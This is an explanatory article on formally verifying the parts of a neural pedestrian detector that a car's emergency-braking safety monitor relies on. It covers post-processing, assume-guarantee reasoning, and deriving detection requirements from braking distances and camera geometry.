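# Proving only the properties of a perception network that a safety monitor relies on

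## What does it mean to prove something about a pedestrian detector?

A pedestrian detector takes a camera image and returns a labelled box around each person in it. It consists of a neural network and some ordinary code that cleans up the network's output. Cars use detectors like this to brake for people the driver has not noticed. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers now fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all the new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. Regulators want better systems, including ones that can brake for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. But in November 2026 the US road-safety agency proposed moving the deadline for these systems from September 2029 to September 2031 because the technology had progressed less than the agency expected, according to Perez's *Feds Want to Delay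 Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026).

Engineers usually judge a pedestrian detector by running it on thousands of labelled images and counting the mistakes. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the network's output has some property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tested.

### From one image to a few boxes

Many detectors belong to a family called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), named for processing each image in a single pass. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) explains that YOLO divides the image into a square grid, and each cell of the grid produces boxes that might contain an object. The number of candidate boxes depends only on the size of the image, so an empty street yields as many as a crowded one. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) represents each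 candidate as a list of numbers giving the position of its centre, its width and height, a confidence score, and a probability for every class of object the network can label. The class with the highest probability becomes the box's label.

Most candidate boxes are useless, and two steps remove them. The confidence threshold first deletes every box whose score is below a fixed value. The remaining boxes often include several around the same person, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) then discards any box that heavily overlaps a more confident box of the same class.

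The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Here is a small example. A pedestrian fills a rectangle 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall. That rectangle, the smallest upright one that encloses the actual person, is the true box; the label that a human annotator draws only approximates it. Suppose the network produces three candidates, and both thresholds stand at 0.5:

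- Box A has the right size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. Its confidence is 0.9.
- Box B sits exactly on the pedestrian, with confidence 0.8.
- Box C sits on a lamp post, with confidence 0.2.

The confidence threshold removes C. A and B overlap in a strip 30 pixels wide and 100 tall, or 3,000 square pixels, and together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000. Their IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. That exceeds 0.5, so NMS discards the less confident box, B. The final output is A, which misses the leftmost quarter of the true box.

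So NMS discarded the better box, because it ranks boxes by confidence and a moving car has no true box to compare them against. The same rule can remove one of the two boxes when two people walk close together. A proof that covers the network but not the post-processing can therefore miss failures that arise only in that last step.

Liu and colleagues use the standard convention that a detector has found an object if at least one final box has the right class and an IoU with the true box of at least some threshold τ. Box A passes at the common value of τ = 0.5, but this doesn't establish whether such a box is good enough to brake on. If no final box qualifies, the detector has missed the object. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list three other output errors: a ghost object where there is nothing, a wrong label,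 and a box of the wrong size.

### Safety monitors and input monitors

A safety monitor is a small, separately checked component that overrides the main system when a safety condition is about to fail. In a car, the main system drives and the monitor brakes. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It pairs a high-performing controller that is too complicated to verify with a simple, verifiable one, and a monitor switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes an aviation example, Auto GCAS, which takes over with a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep aircraft from flying into the ground.

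*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version of Simplex for self-driving cars. A machine-learning layer perceives, plans and drives, while a safety layer looks for obstacles that the machine-learning layer has missed. In the earlier design, the safety layer could respond only by bringing the car to a full stop. In the newer one, it first sends its constraints to the machine-learning layer and requests a new plan, and it overrides that layer only if the new plan also violates them. The approach is attractive because the safety argument depends on the simple safety layer, whatever the more complicated machine-learning layer does.

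That works as long as the monitor has reliable information about what is in front of the car. The safety layer that Bansal and colleagues use has its own laser-based obstacle detector, which contains no neural network. Other designs decide when to brake from a neural network's output, so the quality of the braking depends on the quality of the detector.

SMIRK, the emergency brake that Borg and colleagues built in a driving simulator, is one of these. The main system is a human driver on a rural road. Radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from collision, the camera network must determine whether it is a pedestrian, and if it is, a braking module applies maximum force. The SMIRK team identified two hazards. The more severe is missing a pedestrian, which carries a high risk of death, though the driver can still brake. The other is braking when no pedestrian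 is there, which can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. A monitor that braked for every object would remove only the first hazard.

An input monitor, by contrast, checks whether the network's input or internal values look familiar, and raises an alarm if they don't. The names are easy to confuse, because *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys both this kind of monitor and some that check the network's outputs, and calls them all "runtime safety monitors".

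Input monitors exist because a car cannot check the detector's boxes against the actual pedestrians while it drives. The network's own confidence gives little warning of errors either. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of the pictures were classified as a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. One remedy they describe is to record which neurons in a layer switch on for each training image, and to raise an alarm when a new image produces a pattern missing from the record.

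An input monitor's alarm concerns the image and does not directly indicate whether the car is about to hit somebody. If a detector misses a pedestrian in an ordinary photograph, the input monitor will raise no alarm. SMIRK also has an input monitor, called a safety cage, which rejects camera input unlike the training data to prevent ghost braking. So in SMIRK an alarm counts against braking, which is roughly the opposite of what a safety monitor does.

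### Precondition, postcondition and verifier

In 1949, Alan Turing published a proof that his program for computing factorials was correct. Factorials have an exact definition, so he could show that the program always produced what the definition required. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses this case to explain why the same plan fails for image recognition. There is no mathematical definition of a cat in a picture, which is why people train a network to recognize one. The same is true of pedestrians. People can still write down narrower properties that a good network should have, and try to prove that the network has them.

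A property of this kind has a precondition, which describes the inputs that the proof covers, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output for all of those inputs. Albarghouthi's smallest example uses a function that adds 1 to its input instead of a network. The precondition is that the input is at most 0.1, and the postcondition is that the output is at most 1. The property is false, because the input 0.1 gives 1.1. An input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition is called a counterexample.

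For a detector, start from one photograph x₀ with a pedestrian in it, and let every pixel value run from 0 to 1. A typical property is then:

*For every image x whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, the detector returns a box labelled "pedestrian" whose IoU with the true box is at least τ.*

The part before the comma about the pixels is the precondition, and the rest is the postcondition. A verifier is a program that takes the network and the property and tries to determine whether a counterexample exists. There are too many possible images to test each one. Liu and colleagues use images of 640 by 640 pixels in three colours, or 1,228,800 numbers per image. If each number could only stay the same or move one step up or down, the count of possible images would have more than half a million digits. Many verifiers instead compute, layer by layer, ranges that contain every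 output the network can produce for the images the precondition allows.

The result of verification depends on the property as much as on the network. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, checked a traffic-sign detector on 100 images with a very small ε of 0.0001. They proved that it kept finding the sign in all 100 images with τ at 0.5, in 84 with τ at 0.6, and in 55 with τ at 0.7. Only the postcondition changed, becoming stricter as τ rose.

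### How many images does one proof cover?

Preconditions vary widely in scope. The narrowest kind, and by far the most studied, covers one image and its perturbation set, meaning all the images that can be made from it by a bounded change such as slight noise or a shift in brightness. The property above is of this type. It is easy to write down because the photograph already contains the pedestrian and someone can draw the box by hand. It is also local, so a proof about one photograph of a woman at a crossing implies nothing about the next photograph, in which she has taken another step.

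A more useful precondition would cover a described class of scenes, such as every image of a pedestrian within 30 metres in daylight. Proofs this broad exist for networks with few, meaningful inputs. Albarghouthi describes a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders, using inputs that include the two aircraft's speeds, the angles between them and their distance. The network scores each manoeuvre, and the aircraft performs the one with the lowest score. One property researchers checked is that the score for doing nothing stays below a set limit whenever the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft itself is fast. The distance condition here is an inequality on one of the inputs. "Within 30 metres" can't be written that way for a pedestrian detector, because a camera image consists of pixel values and none of them is the distance to the pedestrian.

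Laser sensors make this easier too. The obstacle detector in Bansal and colleagues' safety layer is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for the guarantee to apply. This single inequality covers a whole class of real scenes, but the detector uses a classical geometric algorithm, and the guarantee establishes only that an obstacle is present, not what it is.

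The widest scope is correctness on every possible image. Some networks do have properties that can be specified for all inputs. Albarghouthi mentions a network that models a pendulum, for which one can require that the predicted energy never rises from one moment to the next. That postcondition comes from physics. Specifying correctness for a detector on every image would require a formula that takes any array of pixels and returns the true boxes, and anyone who had that formula could use it in the car instead of the network.

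### Soundness, and how a proof differs from a test score

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, though it may fail to prove a true one. *PREMAP* (2024), a paper on a verification method, distinguishes soundness from completeness and describes a complete verifier as one that always reaches a conclusion. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. A sound verifier is valuable because its proofs can be relied on, so the main question is how often it can prove a property.

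One of the detectors that Elboher and colleagues tested finds a single handwritten digit on a black background, a far easier job than finding pedestrians. It does well by ordinary measures, identifying the right digit 98.4% of the time with an average IoU of 0.864. The team then ran a verifier on 680 queries, each covering one image and one limit on the noise. The verifier proved the property in 183 cases, found a counterexample in 240, and reached no answer in 257. The noise in a counterexample is chosen to cause a failure, and random noise of the same size might be harmless, so these results don't mean that the detector fails on a third of its images. But the detector's accuracy and average IoU don't show which of the 680 queries have counterexamples.

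A test score is an average over the images that someone happened to collect. The SMIRK team set requirements of this kind. The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it may miss no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. A network could meet the 7% limit with misses scattered at random or concentrated on people in dark coats, and the score would be the same. A proof covers every input that satisfies its precondition, without exception. But test images vary in ways that a perturbation set does not, with different people, distances and walking directions, so someone deciding whether to trust a detector would want both a proof and test results.

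A statistical guarantee falls between a test score and a proof. Liu and colleagues draw random images from a perturbation set and conclude, with a stated level of confidence, that the detector finds the object in at least a stated share of the set. Unlike a test score, this guarantee also covers the images in the set that nobody drew. But it allows a small share of failures, and an unlucky sample can make the conclusion wrong.

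Soundness also guarantees only that a proved property holds as written, not that it is the right property to prove. If an annotator drew the box around the pedestrian's shadow, a sound verifier can prove that the detector will keep finding the shadow. Albarghouthi counts himself among the verification researchers who think stating the right property is harder than proving it.

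## Why prove only what the monitor relies on?

One way to find the right property is to start from the code that uses the detector's output and ask what that code needs. A safety monitor that brakes for pedestrians needs much less than perfect perception. The argument for proving only that much has four steps:

1. Nobody can formally state what it means for a detector to be correct on every image.
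2. The monitor's own safety proof doesn't need a correct detector. It relies on the detector only through some assumption, A.
3. A is weaker than correctness, because it ignores distant people, harmless errors and fine distinctions between classes.
4. If the network satisfies A, and A is enough for the rest of the car to stay safe, then the car is safe.

For example, A could be the property that whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path and within 30 metres, the detector returns a box labelled "pedestrian" that covers them. If someone proved this, the monitor could still work even if the detector overlooked people on the far pavement or confused vans with lorries.

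The logic is solid, but it is less clear that A is much easier to state than correctness, or that anyone can show A holds on a real street.

### Specifying the car instead of the network

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) think it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to write a specification for a module that tells humans apart from other objects. In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) asks, "How do you specify 'a car'?" The same problem would arise without neural networks, because a detector that engineers wrote by hand would also lack a definition to check it against.

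Their solution is to specify the whole system. Seshia's example is an emergency brake made up of a camera, an object-detecting network and a controller, installed in a car that moves among other objects. The property is

*G (dist(ego vehicle, object) > Δ)*

where G means "at all times", the ego vehicle is the car itself, and Δ is a minimum distance. This is easy to state because it concerns positions on a road and doesn't mention the network's inputs or outputs at all.

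The claim that correctness has no formal statement is slightly too strong, because someone could write, "for every scene, and every image a camera could take of it, the detector's boxes match the people in the scene." That sentence has a clear meaning, but a verifier can't use it because nobody has a mathematical description of which images go with which scenes. The example of A above also mentions pedestrians, so proving it requires part of the same description.

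Seshia and colleagues avoid this difficulty by suggesting that the network may not need a formal specification. They think a "likely specification" inferred from its behaviour could be enough for testing. That is reasonable, but a proof that the car keeps its distance has to state what it relies on the network to do.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Call the detector N, and let M be everything else: the monitor, the brakes and the motion of the car. Let Φ be the safety property of the whole car, and let P describe the conditions that the proof takes for granted, such as daylight, a clean lens and working brakes. Write ⟨X⟩ C ⟨Y⟩ to mean that component C ensures Y whenever X holds. The last step of the argument is then:

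- ⟨P⟩ N ⟨A⟩: under conditions P, the detector's output satisfies A.
- ⟨P and A⟩ M ⟨Φ⟩: under conditions P, and given output that satisfies A, the rest of the car keeps Φ true.
- Therefore ⟨P⟩ N ∥ M ⟨Φ⟩: under conditions P, the two running together keep Φ true.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning and use it to verify large programs one piece at a time. It is useful here because it separates the proof about M from the proof about N. The statement about M involves speeds, distances and braking forces, which control engineers already know how to analyse, while the statement about N involves a fixed network and a set of images.

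A car's camera images depend on how the car has been driving. If P includes a speed limit, M has to keep the car within it, so the statement about N depends on M and the reasoning could become circular. Engineers usually avoid this by reasoning frame by frame. They show that P holds at the start and that, as long as A has held so far, M keeps P true for the next frame.

They also have to check that M uses nothing about the detector except A. Suppose the monitor judges whether a pedestrian is getting closer by checking whether the box is growing. If the box is far too large in one frame and tight in the next, it covers the pedestrian both times but makes them appear to move away. For this monitor, A would also have to limit the size of the box. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake described earlier, tracks objects by radar, so it depends less on the exact shape of the box.

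How much A requires therefore depends on design choices. Perception contracts extend the idea to a whole control loop by listing the allowed outputs for every true state. Some monitors avoid A altogether by using their own sensors, and *Certified Control* proposes a monitor that checks evidence the main system supplies.

### Is the assumption any easier than correctness?

A is logically weaker than correctness, because every correct detector satisfies it and so do some incorrect ones. Seshia shows why the difference matters with a simulated emergency brake that uses Inception-v3, a standard image classifier. The method replaces the network with a simpler function, then uses an analysis of the whole system to guide the search for errors in the network itself. The search found one misclassification that was "not of concern" and another that was a real hazard, though an ordinary accuracy score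 would have counted them equally.

Weaker postconditions are also easier to prove, as Elboher and colleagues' results for traffic signs showed, but each of those proofs covered only one photograph and its perturbation set. "Every pedestrian within 30 metres" covers children, wheelchair users and somebody carrying a mattress, in every kind of clothing and from every angle. The distance limit excludes people who occupy only a few pixels, which probably helps a lot, but it doesn't exclude any kind of pedestrian. So A is weaker than full correctness but still much stronger than the local properties that researchers usually prove. Someone who accepts that correctness is impossible to specify should suspect the same of A.

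A could require a box around any object of a certain size in the car's path, without mentioning pedestrians. It would then depend on geometry rather than on what people look like, although verification would still require knowing which images contain such an object. Seshia's distance property also refers to objects without specifying their class. But a car that brakes for every object creates the second of SMIRK's two hazards, unnecessary braking. SMIRK would also no longer need the network, since its radar already finds objects.

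The example of A has another weakness. A detector could satisfy it by ignoring the camera and always returning one box, labelled "pedestrian", that covers the entire image. Any pedestrian who appears would be inside the box, but a car that relied on this detector would brake all the time.

So A needs a companion requirement that limits false alarms, which covers all the streets where nobody is in the way. Engineers could prove A and only test the companion. This is sensible if a false alarm merely wastes time, but harder to defend if the system brakes with maximum force on a rural road with another car close behind.

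### Where the difficulty goes

The assume-guarantee rule is valid, so any remaining problem must lie in its premises. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) explains that a property proved of a model carries over to the real system if the assumptions connecting the model to that system and its surroundings hold. If those assumptions fail, the proof is still mathematically correct, but nobody should rely on it on the road.

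To examine how well researchers state these assumptions, they then collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 about cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Each assumption or guarantee could receive several labels. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the labels. Among assumptions, 53.8% of the labels concerned modelling, such as how a paper simplifies the system, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Perception also made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees.

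One would hope for the opposite, because A ought to be among the most prominent assumptions of a safety proof that depends on a detector. The survey is weaker evidence about actual cars, because its search terms probably under-represented perception research and authors may omit assumptions to meet page limits. Some perception assumptions may also be counted under the broad modelling labels.

Li and colleagues point to one proof that does better, showing that a controller is safe if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. This condition is precise enough to use in a proof and to test. SMIRK's limit on misses in consecutive frames looks similar but allows exceptions, so a proof that needs the limit to always hold couldn't use it.

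Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state the minimum detection rate their guarantee needs for safety-critical classes, and show how the guarantee changes when that rate falls. In the braking example, researchers would report what happens if the detector first finds the pedestrian at 25 metres instead of 30.

Much of the difficulty has moved into the assumptions, but moving it can still be useful. Seshia and colleagues want assumptions about the environment to be as weak as possible and easy for the system to monitor while it runs. A car can check its speed, whether its radar is working and perhaps whether it is raining. If one of these conditions fails, it can slow down or hand control back to the driver. It can't check A in the same way, because noticing a missed pedestrian requires another means of detecting pedestrians. This is a good reason to focus the proof effort on A.

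If we can't prove A, we may have to settle for an estimate. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes such an approach by the computer scientist Sayan Mitra and colleagues. They show that the system is safe if the network's error stays within certain bounds, then give a statistical guarantee of whether and to what degree a given network meets those bounds. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada has tested the method on landing a drone on an aircraft carrier.

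Using a statistical guarantee weakens the conclusion of the rule. Suppose A fails in at most one frame in a million. At ten frames per second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 frames, so the chance of at least one failure in that hour could be as high as 3.6%. A single bad frame will rarely cause a crash, because the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later. An assumption about several frames together would therefore be more useful, but estimating how often it fails requires accounting for runs of misses, because a detector that misses somebody in one frame may well miss them in the next.

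### Can proven code fence in an unproven driver?

In 2024, supporters and sceptics of provable safety argued over a more ambitious plan that covers entire self-driving cars. The plan starts with an operating system that engineers have proved free of certain bugs. A learned system drives the car, and a gate made of simple, proven code blocks any action that would break formal rules of safe driving, such as those in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). Safety then depends on the sensors being correct, among other conditions.

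Sceptics answered that if the gate allows only actions that someone can prove safe, it will block so much that the car can't drive well. If it allows more, some unproved actions will get through. The supporters' best reply is that driving is a favourable case, because most of the rules come down to limits on speed and distance, which simple code can check, and because the gate doesn't have to prove that the car drives well. Ordinary testing can establish that.

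This reply works for the gate's code but not for its input. The gate can check the distance to a pedestrian only if the detector has found her, so even a perfectly verified gate will approve driving into a pedestrian the detector has missed. "Correct sensing" must therefore include the network's interpretation of the image as well as a working camera. Engineers have good methods for ensuring that the camera works, based on failure rates and spare parts, but a spare camera is little help if both cameras feed the same network and it fails to recognise people in dark coats.

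The two sides also disagreed about what the proof would show. Sceptics pointed out that roads can be slippery, software can misread the layout of a street, and pedestrians don't follow a formal model of reasonable behaviour. This criticism narrowed the claim from cars *having* accidents only when their sensors are wrong to cars *causing* accidents only then.

Some narrowing of this kind is unavoidable. A fast car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out two metres ahead, so a proof about braking must assume that the pedestrian becomes visible while the car has room to stop. Li and colleagues found that many published safety guarantees likewise hold only from certain starting states.

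A broader objection applies to any proof about the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to give AI systems safety guarantees by combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier. Sceptics reply that proofs apply to symbols, and that models of the world are approximations. For example, NASA engineers used formal tools to check part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check could rule out errors in the design's logic, but it proved nothing about the landing, and a faulty transistor could still have ruined the mission.

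Supporters can answer that engineers have never needed certainty about the physical world. Engineers design bridges using equations and tables of material properties, they know roughly where those models stop working, and bridges rarely collapse. A formal proof can add assurance that a design follows the rules.

This is a good defence of the proof about M, since engineers measure and tabulate how brakes and tyres behave, but a much weaker defence of the proof about N, because nobody has a comparable table for how pedestrians look to a camera. Even so, the sceptics mainly object to promises of certainty about the world, and they accept that proofs about simplified models can make cars safer. One suggestion from the 2024 debate was to state every assumption openly and measure progress by how far the list of assumptions shrinks. By that measure, a braking proof that covers only adults in daylight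 would be worth having, and extending it to children at dusk would be a clear improvement.

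## What must the detector get right for the car to stop in time?

Assumption A required the detector to cover every pedestrian in the car's path within 30 metres. That distance follows from the car's speed, its brakes and how long the safety monitor waits before it acts.

Suppose a car is driving at a steady 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, on a flat, dry road. One camera takes ten images a second. The monitor brakes once the detector has reported a pedestrian in the car's path, at an estimated range of 30 metres or less, in three frames in a row. It waits for three frames so that a false detection in a single frame doesn't stop the car.

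### Where the 30 metres comes from

| What uses up the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for three frames | 13.9 × 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Reaction, from the third frame to full braking | 13.9 × 0.5 | 6.9 |
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 13.9² / (2 × 6) | 16.1 |
| Safety margin | | 0.5 |
| Total | | 27.7 |

Reaction and braking alone take 23 metres. The wait for three useful frames is at most 0.3 seconds. In the worst case, the car passes the 30-metre mark just after the camera has taken an image, so the first useful frame comes 0.1 seconds later and the third 0.3 seconds later. Rounding the total distance up to 30 metres leaves 2.3 metres to spare.

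Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a more general formula in responsibility-sensitive safety, their set of formal driving rules. A car at speed v that follows another at speed u should keep a distance of at least

*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c*

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time, b is how hard it then brakes at the least, and c is the hardest the front car might brake. With a stationary obstacle (u = 0) and no acceleration (a = 0), the formula gives the same 23 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the rule along a lane don't collide. This is a proof about M, the rest of the car.

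The formula also assumes that the car holds a steady speed before braking and that the road is dry. If the main system accelerates at 2 m/s² until the brakes engage, the car in the example needs about 32 metres, including the wait and the margin. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², it needs about 36 metres. The conditions P must therefore include both assumptions, or the monitor must use a longer distance when either fails.

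The half-metre margin matches the rule Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give for a pedestrian standing on a residential road. The rule assumes she might accelerate towards the car at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow to a stop at the same rate, covering 50 cm. By the same arithmetic, someone already running at the car at 10 km/h would cover about 5 metres, though Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put it at roughly 15. Either distance is more than the example allows for.

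Borg and colleagues report a test of SMIRK in which a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK recognised her in the first possible frame and braked at once, but the car still hit her at almost full speed, so no improvement to the detector would have helped.

### From metres to pixels

Suppose the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An object of size S metres at a range of r metres then spans 1,000 × S / r pixels. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide is about 57 pixels tall and 17 wide at 30 metres.

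The monitor also needs the range, and a single camera doesn't measure it directly. The height of the box is a poor guide, because a child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall as an adult at 31. The row of the image where the feet touch the road is better. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, feet at range r appear y = 1,500 / r rows below the horizon, so the monitor can compute

*r = 1,500 / y*

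A person's feet appear 50 rows below the horizon at a range of 30 metres, but only 25 rows below it at 60 metres. An error of one row changes the computed range by about r² / 1,500 metres, where r is the range in metres. That is 0.6 metres at a range of 30 metres and 2.4 metres at 60, so doubling the range quadruples the error.

The car can stop too late only if the detector places the bottom of the box too high, which makes the pedestrian seem farther away than she is and delays braking. The spare 2.3 metres allow the bottom edge to be up to four rows too high. If the edge is too low, she seems closer and the car brakes early, which is a nuisance and sometimes a hazard to the traffic behind.

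Four rows is a small margin. If the nose of the car dips by a quarter of a degree, everything in the image moves up by slightly more than four rows. A parked car that hides the lowest half metre of a pedestrian's legs causes a much larger error. Her lowest visible part is then 33 rows below the horizon, and the monitor estimates her distance as 45 metres instead of 30. The example also assumes the camera is at the front bumper. Real cameras are usually behind the windscreen, and the extra metre or two would use up most of the spare distance.

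Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list distance estimation as one of the camera's two main weaknesses. They compensate with a detailed 3D map of the lanes, plus radar and laser sensors. The running example still uses a single camera because this shows clearly how an error in the box leads to an error in braking.

### The requirement, and the words in it that are still vague

For a pedestrian p, let r be the true range in metres, x the sideways distance from the middle of the car's path, H the person's height, and V the share of the body that nothing hides from the camera. Then A becomes:

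*For every pedestrian p and every frame t: if r ≤ 30, |x| ≤ 1, H ≥ 1 and V = 1 in frames t, t + 1 and t + 2, then in each of these frames the detector returns a box labelled "pedestrian" that covers p.*

If a pedestrian is already standing in the path, whether the car stops in time depends on three frames, taken when the pedestrian is between about 26 and 30 metres away. This is a much smaller set of images than "every pedestrian within 30 metres" suggests, although images of closer pedestrians would also matter for slower cars and for people who step out later.

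The precondition describes the actual person, not the detector's output. An example from *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which presents a formal language for requirements that extend over several frames, shows why this matters. The example requires that if the detector reports a pedestrian with a probability above 0.8, the probability stays above 0.7 for the next second and the box doesn't overlap another. A recorded stream of detections satisfied this requirement because it contained no pedestrian with a probability above 0.8. A detector that never found anybody would also satisfy it. Requirements like this are useful for checking that a detector is consistent, but a monitor can't use them to establish that the road is clear.

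The numbers make the formula look more precise than it is. At least three of its terms still need a definition.

In SMIRK's simulator, a **pedestrian** is one of eight digital figures, all upright, but no such list exists for a real street. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, required data showing the types of people who use crossings in the UK. The public dataset they checked had no people with disabilities and nobody with an umbrella. The condition H ≥ 1 also excludes toddlers and anyone lying in the road. It includes a child 1.1 metres tall, but at 30 metres that child is only 37 pixels tall.

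Responsibility-sensitive safety counts an object as exposed from the moment nothing blocks the line of sight to it. V = 1 is a stricter version of the same geometric idea. Neither depends on lighting, so an unobstructed person in a black coat on an unlit road is fully visible by both definitions. Relaxing V to, say, 0.7 would cover many more real pedestrians, but it would also include some whose feet are hidden, which makes the range wrong.

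The 1-metre limit covers only people who are already in front of the car. From the 30-metre mark, the car takes about 3.1 seconds to stop, and in that time someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 4.7 metres. Someone still on the pavement can therefore step in front of the car too late for it to stop. If the requirement included everyone within 5 metres of the path, and the monitor braked for all of them, the car could hardly drive through a town.

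Gauerhof and colleagues treat anyone within one metre of a crossing as about to cross, and accept some unnecessary stops. For Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, what the car must prepare for depends on who has priority. On a residential street the pedestrian has priority, so the car must be ready for her to move. On a road with a pavement the car has priority, so it may assume that she stays on the pavement. If she steps out too close for the car to stop, the car isn't responsible under their rules. This assumption keeps traffic moving, but the proof doesn't cover a common type of collision with pedestrians.

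"Covers" is vague as well, and depends on how one measures the overlap between two boxes.

### How published requirements compare

Gauerhof and colleagues also derived the detector's requirements from the car's. Their car must stop at a crossing if somebody is using it, so the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away, miss each one in at most one frame out of five, and place them within 50 cm of their actual position.

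The 50-metre requirement is based on an estimate that a car travelling at 60 km/h and losing 20 km/h every second needs around 50 metres to stop. That car would stop in three seconds and travel 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in that time only if it didn't slow down at all. The requirement is therefore safer than its justification, because the extra 25 metres can absorb reaction time and waiting, but the amount of slack isn't clear from the requirement alone. The frame rule is there because the car's computer may be too slow to find every object in every frame, and because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame.

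SMIRK reuses the frame rule and the 50 cm limit, but its camera takes ten images a second, compared with 30 for Gauerhof and colleagues' camera. Five frames therefore last half a second on SMIRK instead of a sixth of a second. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, its four-second trigger corresponds to 78 metres, which probably explains why several of its requirements apply up to 80 metres.

In the running example, one pixel at 30 metres corresponds to 3 cm sideways, so the detector could easily meet the 50 cm limit in that direction. Meeting it in range would be impossible to guarantee, because one pixel row corresponds to 60 cm. A position requirement for a camera should therefore set separate limits for sideways position and range, and the range limit should be strict only for overestimates.

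Gauerhof and colleagues tested a small experimental network in 2020 using the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of pedestrians missed over settings that allow few or many false alarms. The rate was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall, the range that includes the 57-pixel adult. Newer networks should do much better, but the sixfold difference shows that an average over all sizes is a poor guide to performance at the distance where the car has to decide whether to brake.

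Several researchers have designed scores that account for distance. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, use the distances from responsibility-sensitive safety to determine which missed objects are critical. A miss that would probably have led to a death reduces the score to zero. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, weight each object by how far away it is, how close it would pass to the car and how soon. They compared nine detectors on a public driving dataset, and in several settings the detectors that ranked best by the usual measure were no longer the best choice under this weighting.

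Weighted scores help an engineer choose between detectors, but they don't show whether any of them is good enough for a particular car. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) comes closer by computing the probability that the car meets a requirement. The requirement is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always or eventually. The method starts with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector gives each label to each true class. It combines this table with the car's controller into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and computes the probability from the chain. The paper's example is a car approaching a pedestrian on the pavement.

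One table for all distances would mix easy pedestrians at 10 metres with hard ones at 60. In *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, Badithela and colleagues (2022) therefore let the table's numbers vary with distance. They also replace object classes with the propositions that the requirement mentions, so confusing two classes counts only if it changes whether one of those propositions is true. They found that the best detector depends significantly on the planner and controller that use its output. This supports deriving the requirement from one particular monitor, as the running example does, although their result is a probability, while A allows no exceptions.

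### Why misses come in runs

An engineer who has only a miss rate also needs to know how the misses are distributed. A proof of A would remove that need for the images it covers, because it would rule out misses in them.

Suppose a detector misses 7% of pedestrians, SMIRK's limit. If misses were independent from frame to frame, it would miss the same person three times in a row about once in 2,900 attempts, but if it always missed the same people, such as those in dark coats, it would do so about once in 14. Successive frames, a tenth of a second apart, show the same person in the same clothes against nearly the same background, so whatever caused the first miss is usually still there.

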